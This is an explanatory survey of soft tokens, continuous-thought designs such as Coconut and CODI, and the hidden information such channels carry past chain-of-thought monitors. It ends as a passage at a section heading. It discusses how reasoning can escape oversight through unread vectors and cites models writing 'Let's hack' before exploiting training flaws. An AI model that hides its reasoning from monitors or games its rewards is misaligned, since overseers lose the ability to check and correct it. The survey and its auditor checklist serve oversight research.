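# Hidden Information in Soft Tokens, Continuous Thoughts and Diffusion States

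## What a language model passes from one step to the next

A language model is a neural network that produces text in small units called tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. Most models produce one token at a time, add it to the end of the text so far, and run again on the result. Some newer designs also pass vectors between steps, or pass them instead of tokens. One such vector is a soft token, which is an average of many tokens' vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Another is a continuous thought, a vector from inside the network that goes back in as input without the model choosing a word. Diffusion language models, which revise a whole block of text several times, can also carry vectors from one revision to the next. People can't read these vectors as they can read tokens, so those who supervise AI systems want to know how much hidden information the vectors carry.

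We use *channel* to mean any path by which one step of generation affects the input of a later step. The ordinary language model already has a channel that nobody reads, so we start with it.

### One step of an ordinary transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, by looking it up in a table learned in training. The table holds one embedding for each token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer uses an attention operation to blend in information from earlier positions, then a feed-forward network to transform the result. The vector a layer outputs at a given position is called a hidden state.

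*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses toy numbers to work through the simple arithmetic at the top of the stack. The model takes the top-layer hidden state h at the last position and computes w·h + b for each token in the vocabulary, where w is a learned vector for that token and b is a learned constant. The result is the token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A decoder then picks a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token's embedding enters at the bottom of the stack, and the next step begins.

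Suppose the whole vocabulary is *left*, *right* and *wait*, and the logits are 0.69, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The decoder draws *left*. In another context, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the decoder again draws *left*. The model receives the same embedding as its next input in both cases, although the first choice was much less certain. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that ordinary generation computes a full distribution over the vocabulary, keeps one token and discards the rest.

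Hydari and Iqbal stress that everything before the draw is deterministic if the numerical conditions stay fixed, so the same tokens and weights give the same probabilities. When an ordinary model samples, chance enters at the draw, and the drawn token is visible in the text.

### Why overseers read the chain of thought

A language model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it must produce a token. For harder problems, models write out intermediate results and take them back in as input, which is called chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a hard sum. Developers wanted chain of thought for performance, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a second use, in which another model reads the working and flags what it finds.

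Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why the second use might work. Models may tend to think out loud, though training could erode that tendency. Or they may have to, because on a task with enough serial steps, writing is the only way to carry the working from the end of one step to the beginning of the next. Monitors have caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training environment. But Korbak and colleagues caution that even when a model has to write out its reasoning, this guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part could still happen inside the layers while the written part looks harmless, and some harmful acts may need little reasoning at all.

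The argument from necessity is the stronger of the two, but it depends on the model's architecture. It fails for any model that has another path for carrying a lot of information from its later layers back to its first. That is why the safety researchers Hashim quotes were so alarmed by reports in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model does more of its computation within each step.

### The key-value cache

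An ordinary model also has another path between steps, though it doesn't lead to the bottom of the model. In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position at each layer. To gather information from earlier text, it compares a position's query with the keys of the earlier positions, turns the similarities into weights, and takes the weighted average of the earlier positions' values. The old keys and values do not change when a new token arrives, so the software saves time by storing them in a key-value cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), for a text of T tokens, the cache reduces the computation for attention at each step from an amount that grows with T² to one that grows with T.

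A language model also passes information forward through the vectors it computes at many layers during each step. Every later step can use these vectors, and none of them appears in the output.

Information in the cache can only move up through the layers. In a standard transformer, a computation at position t and layer ℓ can reach a state at an earlier position t′ and layer ℓ′ only if ℓ′ is lower than ℓ. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, whose own design feeds the top hidden state back in. In a standard model with four layers, a result that layer 2 produces at the tenth token is available to layer 3 at the eleventh, and what layer 3 makes of it is available to layer 4 at the twelfth. The chain ends there because the model never caches the top layer's output. However long the text grows, a chain of computation that runs through the cache alone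 can pass through no more layers than the model has. To go further, a result must be output as a token and start again from the bottom layer. The paper calls the cached state "depth-frozen", meaning that it persists but can't be sent back down for another full pass.

So the ordinary transformer has a wide unread channel running sideways and upwards, and a narrow readable one running back down.

Language models use information that they pass from one step to the next without writing it as text. The evidence comes from filler tokens, such as dots, counting numbers or other text that says nothing about the problem. A researcher makes the model answer without any chain of thought, but puts filler between the question and the answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), found that this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45%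 to 51% on a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar gains in models with downloadable weights. On an addition task that combines two facts, Kimi rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens, and DeepSeek from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected if the model works on the problem at the filler positions, because a position can attend only to what came earlier.

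The effect is inconsistent, though. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped a large Qwen model on a variable-counting task, but none helped it on an arithmetic task. On multiplication, filler made of words such as animal names or colours reduced accuracy to near zero, so some filler seems to change how the model behaves in ways unrelated to hidden calculation. No filler matched a real chain of thought. The gains are modest, but they mean that an ordinary model already passes some hidden information through its cache, and whatever a soft token or continuous thought carries is in addition to that.

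### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information is usually measured in *bits*, a unit from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). One bit is the amount that a device with two stable positions, such as a switch, can store. Three switches have eight possible settings and can store three bits.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If the outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. The entropy is 1.5 bits for the first three-word example, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. It is only about 0.16 bits for the second, where *left* had a probability of 0.98, because an observer who already expects *left* learns little from seeing it.

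*Mutual information* is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know *which* digits are wrong, and that uncertainty subtracts 81 bits from the original 1,000.

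*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of inputs can achieve. A teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of five bits per symbol, even if its operator sends only the letter A and so conveys no information. Similarly, a token from a vocabulary of size |V| can carry at most log₂|V| bits, or about 1.58 bits for a vocabulary of three words.

### What could pass, what the model uses, what a reader can recover

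Discussions of hidden reasoning often slide between capacity, use and legibility, and a number for one of them says little about the others.

A channel's capacity is the amount of information it could carry. Its nominal capacity is set by dimensions and numerical precision alone, or by the noise on the channel. Its usable capacity is the part that a given trained model can recover when someone chooses the vector for that purpose. Neither capacity measures how much information the model uses in normal operation, when much of a vector may have no effect. The used information is the part that changes the model's later behaviour, and finding it requires altering the vector and observing the effect.

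A *legible rendering* is the best available translation of a vector into tokens or text. For written reasoning, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a human can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A fluent rendering can be easy to follow but omit much of that reasoning.

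*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found in three open-weight reasoning models that a monitor can fail to detect information the model appears to use, and can succeed even when internal analysis doesn't isolate how the model uses it. In a study of software vulnerabilities, measurements inside the models gave evidence that certain information was present and influenced the result, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common class, even when it had the reference answer. In a study where a hint from an authority could sway the model's answer, a monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

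*Illegible bandwidth* is the number of bits per step that pass through a channel and affect later steps but are missing from the legible rendering. For example, if a vector could carry 1,000 bits, the model uses 10 of them, and the rendering conveys 7 of those 10, the illegible bandwidth is 3 bits per step. The 990 unused bits don't count because they don't affect later steps. If the rendering instead conveyed 7 bits that the model doesn't use, the illegible bandwidth would be 10 bits per step.

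### Information relative to the visible text

If a model computes a vector deterministically, the vector adds no information to what was already in the prompt, the earlier tokens and the weights. In Shannon's terms, the entropy of the vector given the text and the weights is zero. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) points out that the keys and values in the cache are functions of the token sequence, so all the randomness in them comes from the tokens. The same holds for a hidden state fed back as input, as long as nothing random goes into it.

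The hidden states nearly always determine the text, too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Coarse rounding of the numbers can break this guarantee. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the text from the hidden states. With a vocabulary of *a*, *b* and *c*, it tries each letter in the first position, keeps the one whose hidden state matches, then does the same for the next position. But the algorithm recovers only the text, so it doesn't show an overseer who already has the text which intermediate results the model has worked out or what it will do with them.

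The vector carries the results of computation the model has already done. Suppose a prompt contains two very long numbers and the model's next move depends on whether the middle digit of their product is odd. The prompt determines the answer, so strictly speaking a vector that holds it adds zero bits, although it adds one bit for a monitor that reads the prompt but cannot do the multiplication. Shannon saw the same difficulty in a machine that computes the digits of π. Nobody needs to transmit the digits, since a second machine could compute them at the receiving end, but if that is impractical, an engineer may reasonably treat them as unknown.

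*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer. It fixes a family of predictors that the observer can use, and measures information by how much better the best predictor in that family does with the extra data than without it. Unlike Shannon information, this quantity can grow through processing. For example, decrypting a message creates information for a reader who could not break the cipher. Under this definition, the "extra information" in a vector is how much better, in bits, a specified observer predicts the later steps when it has the vector as well as the visible text and the rendering. A figure for illegible bandwidth therefore has to come with a description of the observer. A causal test is also needed, because a vector can predict behaviour that it does not cause.

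The exception is a design that adds noise to its vectors or makes random choices that it never prints. Its state can hold information that no amount of computation on the text would determine. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies an abstract generator of this kind, which passes k bits of private state from step to step. An outsider can still work out the next token's probabilities from the visible text alone by tracking how likely each possible state is. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, 2^k, so each additional hidden bit roughly doubles it.

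## Feeding back mixtures of token embeddings

The simplest way to pass more information from a transformer's output back to its input is to skip sampling a token and feed in a soft token, the weighted average of the candidate tokens' embeddings. In CIPHER, a 2023 method that predates today's reasoning models, several language models debated a question by sending one another averaged embeddings instead of words. Later work uses the same kind of average within a single model to replace its written chain of thought.

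### One soft step by hand

Write p_i for the probability of token i and e_i for its embedding. The next input is

x = Σ p_i e_i,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Many implementations shorten the sum. A top-k cut keeps only the k most probable tokens, and a top-p cut keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software sets the rest to zero and divides the surviving probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalisation). Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, tried keeping between 5 and 30 tokens. The cut saves computation and removes very improbable tokens, which they regard as noise.

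Take the vocabulary of *left*, *right* and *wait* again, and give the three tokens the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The full mixture is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (0.5, 0.2).

With a top-2 cut, *wait* drops out. The other two weights become 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, so the next input is (0.67, 0.33). An ordinary decoder that drew *left* would have fed in (1, 0). If the model had been nearly certain of *left*, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the full mixture would have been (0.97, 0). The bottom layer therefore receives a different input depending on how confident the model was in *left*.

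Soft Thinking uses mixtures only during the reasoning. The answer has to be ordinary text, so the software needs a rule for switching back. Reasoning models normally end their chain of thought with a special end-of-thinking token, and Soft Thinking leaves the soft phase when that token becomes the most probable one. A second rule, called Cold Stop, has the software insert the token itself once the entropy of the distribution has stayed below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, between 128 and 1,024 in the experiments.

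### Why an untrained model can use mixtures, and how it fails

A weighted average of token embeddings, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, lies in their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three tokens in two dimensions, the hull is the triangle with their embeddings as its corners. Zhang and colleagues hope that staying inside this region keeps soft tokens close to inputs the model can already handle.

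Soft Thinking also justifies feeding in mixtures with an argument from averaging. The exact probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to draw that token. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after *left* and 0.3 after *right*. With the weights from the top-2 example, the average is 0.7. If the model's output depended linearly on its input, feeding in the mixture would give 0.7 in a single run. Transformers are not linear, so the result is an approximation, and Soft Thinking repeats this approximation at every step.

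A mixture's position inside the convex hull doesn't guarantee that the model can handle it, because ordinary training shows the model only the embeddings themselves, not the points between them. Zhang and colleagues fed the reasoning model QwQ-32B the unweighted average of the five most likely tokens' embeddings, which also lies in the hull. The model solved 6.66% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, against 83.33% with probability weights and Cold Stop. Probability weights probably help because one token often has most of the probability, which keeps the mixture close to that token's familiar embedding. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that models not trained on mixtures mostly respond to a mixture as if they had received only its top token. This matters for whether mixtures can hold several reasoning paths.

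Even with properly weighted mixtures, models without Cold Stop tended to start repeating themselves over a long chain and continue until they reached the length limit.

### Soft Thinking's gains depend on the stopping rule

Soft Thinking requires no training, so Zhang and colleagues applied it directly to three existing models. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, average accuracy rose from 83.84% to 86.32% for QwQ-32B, from 81.32% to 83.03% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and from 81.31% to 82.42% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Generations were 11.6%, 22.4% and 17.9% shorter, respectively. On three coding benchmarks, accuracy rose by less than one point and length fell by 16% to 19%.

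There are reasons to discount these figures. The lengths cover only correctly solved problems. The accuracies come from the best of up to 80 combinations of settings, and AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the largest gain, 6.45 points for QwQ-32B, amounts to about two problems. More seriously, mixing without Cold Stop lowered the same model's scores from the 76.88% it got with an ordinary chain of thought to 73.33% on AIME, and from 62.00% to 56.98% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Since the ordinary chain of thought had no Cold Stop in these comparisons, the gain may come largely from stopping at a better time.

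A rerun by Wu and colleagues fits this reading. They ran the published Soft Thinking code on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks, and plain mixtures scored lower than ordinary sampling on all three models: 72.13% against 78.50%, 80.06% against 82.35%, and 79.21% against 82.99%. Their description of the method includes only the first stopping rule, and their QwQ-32B scores (76.67% on AIME 2024 and 57.71% on LiveCodeBench) are much closer to the original results without Cold Stop than to those with it.

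### Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ

If models handle mixtures badly because they have never seen them, training on mixtures is the obvious remedy. The standard way to train reasoning is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts the same question several times, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for the group of attempts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

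Ordinary attempts differ because the model draws tokens at random. Plain soft tokens remove that randomness, so the same question always produces the same sequence of mixtures. Thirty-two attempts would share one chain of thought and could differ only in the final answer, which leaves the algorithm with no better reasoning to reward. The algorithm also works by increasing the log-probability of the choices the model sampled, and a mixture fully determined by the previous step isn't sampled, so it has no log-probability to increase.

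Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, restore the randomness by drawing several tokens before mixing them. Their framework splits each soft step into a rule for selecting k tokens and a rule for combining their embeddings. Soft Thinking is the special case that takes the most probable tokens and weights them by probability. Other versions draw tokens at random without replacement, weight them equally, or make the weights random. The method of Zhuang and colleagues also fits this framework because it combines the full distribution with one sampled token. Jain and Rappazzo trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with two versions on ten reasoning tasks. They report gains of 5% to 35% on seven of the ten, and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training while using half as many attempts per question.

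### Gaussian noise on the vector

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, keep the full mixture and add random noise to it:

x̃ = Σ p_i e_i + σz,

where each coordinate of z comes from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They set σ to about a third of the typical size of the embeddings. The noisy vector x̃ now has a log-probability, which is −‖x̃ − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant. If the noise happens to push x towards *right* in an attempt that succeeds, training moves the mixture in that direction. The extra cost is small, and the chains could run to 512 soft tokens. By comparison, an earlier method that differentiated through the entire chain had managed six continuous steps.

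They trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of mathematics problems. Soft and ordinary training gave broadly similar accuracy on the first attempt, but differed in pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. After training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller Llama reached 97.9% with soft tokens and 94.1% with ordinary ones. The model had scored 96.8% before any training, so most of the gap is due to ordinary training reducing the variety of its answers, which soft training preserved. The larger Llama showed a starker loss. Its first-attempt accuracy on the harder MATH-500 set fell from 44.4% to 20.2% after ordinary training on GSM8K, but was 44.7% after soft training.

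All of these scores come from models that reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time. Butt and colleagues found no benefit from letting the soft-trained models reason in soft tokens instead. The smaller Llama's first-attempt score on GSM8K fell from 77.2% to 74.5%, and its pass@32 fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. A developer could therefore train a model with soft tokens and release it to reason only in ordinary tokens.

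### Gumbel noise on the probabilities

In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) object to adding noise to the vector. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so many different sets of weights produce the same vector. When noise in some direction leads to a correct answer, the algorithm therefore cannot determine which token's probability to raise. The noise can also move the vector outside the convex hull of the token embeddings.

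SofT-GRPO adds the noise earlier, to the logarithms of the probabilities. For each token it draws ε_i = −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1, which gives a so-called Gumbel distribution. It then computes

g_i = log p_i + ε_i,  y_i = exp(g_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j/τ),

and feeds in Σ y_i e_i. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. In the three-token example, suppose the noise is 0.2 for *left*, 1.1 for *right* and −0.4 for *wait*. The values of g are then about −0.31, −0.10 and −2.70. With τ = 0.5 the weights come out at 0.40, 0.60 and almost zero, so *right* has overtaken *left*. With τ = 0.1, the setting in SofT-GRPO, they are 0.11, 0.89 and practically zero, which is close to an ordinary draw of *right*.

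The Gumbel distribution is the natural choice here because, over many draws, each token gets the largest weight exactly as often as its probability says it should, so *left* would get it 60% of the time. The noisy mixture therefore behaves like an ordinary random draw, except that it keeps some weight on the other tokens. The weights also remain non-negative and add up to 1, so the vector stays inside the hull.

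For training, the software stores the values of g from each attempt and computes their log-probability under the updated model, which is the sum over tokens of −(g_i − log p_i) − exp(−(g_i − log p_i)). Each p_i has its own term in this sum, so one successful attempt can adjust the probabilities of several tokens at the same step.

Wu and colleagues had already tried Gumbel noise without training. It raised the averages of their three models to 79.55%, 83.04% and 83.41%, each between 0.4 and 1.1 points above ordinary sampling. Zheng and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with SofT-GRPO and with ordinary GRPO, and compared them on five mathematics benchmarks. SofT-GRPO's first-attempt accuracy was 0.13 points higher on average, practically a tie, and its pass@32 was 2.19 points higher. Replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise on the probabilities cut the smallest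 model's average first-attempt accuracy from 61.4% to 53.8%.

The method is also fragile. It mixes at most five tokens, drawn from those that make up the top 95% of the probability. Training collapsed when the researchers removed the 95% limit or raised τ from 0.1 to 0.25. They suspect that the soft tokens had left the region of embeddings familiar from pre-training. If so, that region must be much smaller than the convex hull, because these mixtures were still inside the hull.

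### Successors in 2026

*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws K tokens independently at each step, usually three, and merges their embeddings without adding noise. When one token has most of the probability, the draws tend to be identical and the step is an ordinary one. The log-probability of a merged token is the sum of the log-probabilities of the K draws, so reinforcement learning applies directly. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.7%, compared with 44.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two draws were enough to reach 49.6%.

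Much of this gain may come from a tight length limit. Tang and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per response, and their untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024 with an ordinary chain of thought. The same model scored 55.7% when Zheng and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Any method that shortens the reasoning will help under a short limit. Raising the limit for the ordinary chain of thought to 5,120 tokens lifted its average over six benchmarks from 35.8% to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% that an untrained multiplex model scored with 4,096.

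*LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gumbel noise with a simpler training rule, which treats the noisy weights of a successful attempt as targets for the model's own probabilities. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 45.30% on the first attempt, against 43.51% with GRPO. In the same paper, the method of Butt and colleagues had a pass@32 of 62.29%, below GRPO's 67.56%, whereas Butt and colleagues had found the reverse. A difference in how the models reasoned at test time could explain this, because the original pass@32 advantage was clearest with ordinary tokens.

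Later papers try to control the noise better. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) attributes instability in SofT-GRPO to its unconstrained Gumbel noise, while *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) applies much the same method to spatial problems. *DLaR* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the noise stronger at steps where the model is less certain and weakens it overall as training proceeds. The paper reports an average first-attempt accuracy of 46.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with the same method, the top token's probability stayed above 0.97 at every soft step on GSM8K. Before noise was added, all the other tokens together therefore had less than 3% of the weight in a typical mixture, so this model seldom produced the rich blend that a soft token can hold.

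| Method | Tokens in each mixture | Source of randomness | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | top 5 to 30 | none | nothing |
| Jain and Rappazzo | k selected tokens | drawing tokens | probabilities of one or all of the selected tokens |
| Butt and colleagues | whole vocabulary | Gaussian noise on the vector | the position of the mixed vector |
| Zheng and colleagues | up to 5 | Gumbel noise on log-probabilities | probabilities of all tokens kept |
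| Tang and colleagues | usually 3 draws | drawing tokens | probabilities of the drawn tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | up to 30 | Gumbel noise on log-probabilities | probabilities of all tokens kept |

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor who has to examine a soft-token model should establish the following.

- Whether the released model uses soft tokens at all, or only used them in training. If it does use them, the auditor also needs the rule that ends the soft phase, since a model that rarely meets the rule will do more of its work out of sight.
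- Which tokens enter each mixture, and with what weights. Without noise on the vector itself, a log of the tokens and their weights is enough to rebuild the input. Multiplex Thinking with equal weights is the easiest case, because the names of the three drawn tokens describe the vector completely. A log of only the top token leaves out exactly what the soft token adds.
- The numerical precision of the weights and of the sum. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. If one token dominates the mixture, another with a weight of 0.001 will alter only a minority of the coordinates after rounding. In a 32-bit format it would alter nearly all of them.
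- Where the noise enters, how strong it is, and whether it stays on after training. An auditor can't reproduce noisy soft tokens from the prompt and the weights unless the operator saves the noise or the random seed. Noise also limits how much a vector can carry.
- Whether training gradients pass through the mixture. Soft Thinking's mixtures are a by-product of predicting text, and no training has shaped them into messages for later steps. Reinforcement learning with noise does reward mixtures that help later steps, but only through one score for the whole attempt. Differentiating through the chain is more direct, since it tells the model how to change each number in the vector, and should therefore make a private code easier to learn. Some designs give the thoughts no direct training signal. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that fed back deterministic hidden states,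 where the gradient from GRPO reached only the words after the thoughts until the experimenters switched to Gumbel sampling. Even then the thoughts can change, because the same network weights produce both the thoughts and the words.

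## Feeding back hidden states

A soft token is built from the model's predictions about the next word, so it contains only information that has passed through those predictions. Another family of designs feeds back the hidden state itself, using the final layer's vector as the next input. This vector carries whatever the model has computed in it, whether or not it bears on the next word. Unlike a soft token, it can't be described by a short list of tokens and weights.

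### Coconut

The best-known design of this kind is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced it at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The software puts a start marker after the question. From then on, the last hidden state at each position becomes the input at the next, without the model producing a token. If the start marker is at position 11, the hidden state from position 11 is the input at position 12, the hidden state from position 12 is the input at position 13, and so on. An end marker switches the model back to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues tried training the model to predict when to stop, but they used a fixed number of thoughts because it worked about as well.

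A model trained only on text has never received a hidden state as input, so Coconut introduces them in stages. For example, a school word problem about the yearly cost of cutting grass has four written steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2/0.5 = 4, 12/4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model has to write the second step from them. A stage later, four thoughts replace the first two steps. By the end, the model goes from the question to the answer through six thoughts, with no written steps.

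Training scores the model only on the text that remains, and gradients flow back from that text through the whole chain of thoughts. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains each thought to help predict what comes later rather than to compress the step it replaced, so nothing in the training keeps a thought translatable into words.

The main Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for a written chain of thought and 16.5% for answering directly. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, it scored 99.8%, against 98.8% for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a harder set in which many paths from the starting point are wrong, it scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for written reasoning.

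Nearly all the gain on ProsQA came from the staged training rather than the continuous thoughts. In the same paper's controls, a model that went through the same stages with a fixed pause token in place of each thought scored 96.6%, and one with nothing in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5%. GSM8K is better evidence for the feedback itself, since the same two controls scored only 24.1% and 21.6%. Without the stages, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, worse than answering directly.

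The benefit also shrank in larger models. Compared with direct answering, Coconut with one thought per deleted step raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and from 42.2% to 43.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Searching several paths at once

A ProsQA puzzle lists facts such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The facts form a graph with an arrow from each category to the categories that contain it, and the solver has to find which candidate can be reached from Tom. A written chain of thought follows one arrow at a time. Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut searches breadth-first, considering all the nodes one arrow away together before moving on to those two arrows away.

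They tested this by cutting the latent phase short and making the model write the next step. In one puzzle, after a single thought, the model spread its probability over four categories, with 0.33 on the most likely, *lempus*. After two thoughts, it put 0.87 on *rorpus*, a category reached through one of the other three. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

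This is weak evidence that the vector holds several paths. Any model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is hard to predict. The model can also attend to the question when it writes the step, so the alternatives may not come from the thought. Models using pause tokens, which don't feed back the top layer's hidden state, solved the puzzles almost as well. Causal tests that alter the thoughts themselves give better evidence.

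The theoretical case is firmer but narrower. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use D continuous thoughts to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. D is the diameter of the graph, the greatest number of arrows needed to get from one node to another. Each thought is a superposition, a single vector made by adding together the embeddings of many nodes.

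Suppose arrows lead from *r* to *a* and *b*, from *a* to *c*, and from *b* to *d*, while *e* is out of reach. Assume that each node's embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. An idealised breadth-first search starts with the vector **r** and adds the newly reached nodes at each step, rescaling the sum to length 1:

- after one step, (**r** + **a** + **b**)/√3
- after two steps, (**r** + **a** + **b** + **c** + **d**)/√5

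The model checks whether a node is in the set by taking the inner product of the thought with that node's embedding. The result is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for *d* and 0 for *e*. A single vector therefore encodes whether each node is in the set. ProsQA graphs have 23 nodes on average. Naming one node takes about 4.5 bits and specifying a set of nodes takes up to 23, so a monitor that translates such a thought into its single best-matching node would lose most of its content.

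For ordinary chain of thought with a fixed number of layers, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for a graph of n nodes. Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether fewer written steps could be enough. Their theorem shows that superposition can work, but not that text must be slower.

The proof also assumes that all embeddings are at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. Language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. The full-bandwidth transformer, discussed below, has 1,536 dimensions and 100,352 tokens. Its embeddings therefore overlap, which makes it hard for both the model and an auditor to tell which embeddings went into a sum of many.

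Superposition can arise in training even when it isn't an explicit target. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on only the best path for each graph, and its continuous thoughts still came to encode several candidate nodes. It outperformed a 12-layer model trained to write out its steps. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up, analyses how this training produces superposition. These results come from small transformers on one graph problem, so they are weak evidence about whether a general language model would reason the same way.

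### CODI learns from its own written reasoning

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's weak GSM8K score to its training in stages, because a model that learns one stage badly carries the error into the next. CODI replaces the stages with self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher, it is given the question and a correct written chain of thought, and learns to produce that chain and the answer. As student, it gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. A small network adjusts each hidden state before it goes back into the model.

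The link between the two roles is a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". Just before the answer, the hidden states at the colon should summarise the reasoning so far. Training therefore minimises three terms together:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction losses for the teacher and the student. L_KD is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, over all layers. Its gradient passes only through the student's hidden states, so they move towards the teacher's. Without L_KD, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. Keeping that step cut accuracy to 31.7%.

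CODI scored 43.7%, nearly matching the 44.1% of a written chain of thought, and ran about 2.7 times as fast. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) runs causal tests on Coconut and CODI and reproduces both on a 4-billion-parameter model.

CODI's thoughts are partly readable. Shen and colleagues used the model's token embeddings to find the five tokens that best matched each thought. Among correctly solved problems, these tokens included the intermediate result 97.1% of the time when there was only one, and the match rate was 75.0% when there were three. They then trained GPT-2 to write the same kind of results and operators as text, and it scored 35.7%, well below CODI. They conclude that the thoughts carry more information than the decoded tokens. This is plausible, but learning to write in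 terse notation is a different task from learning to reason in vectors.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

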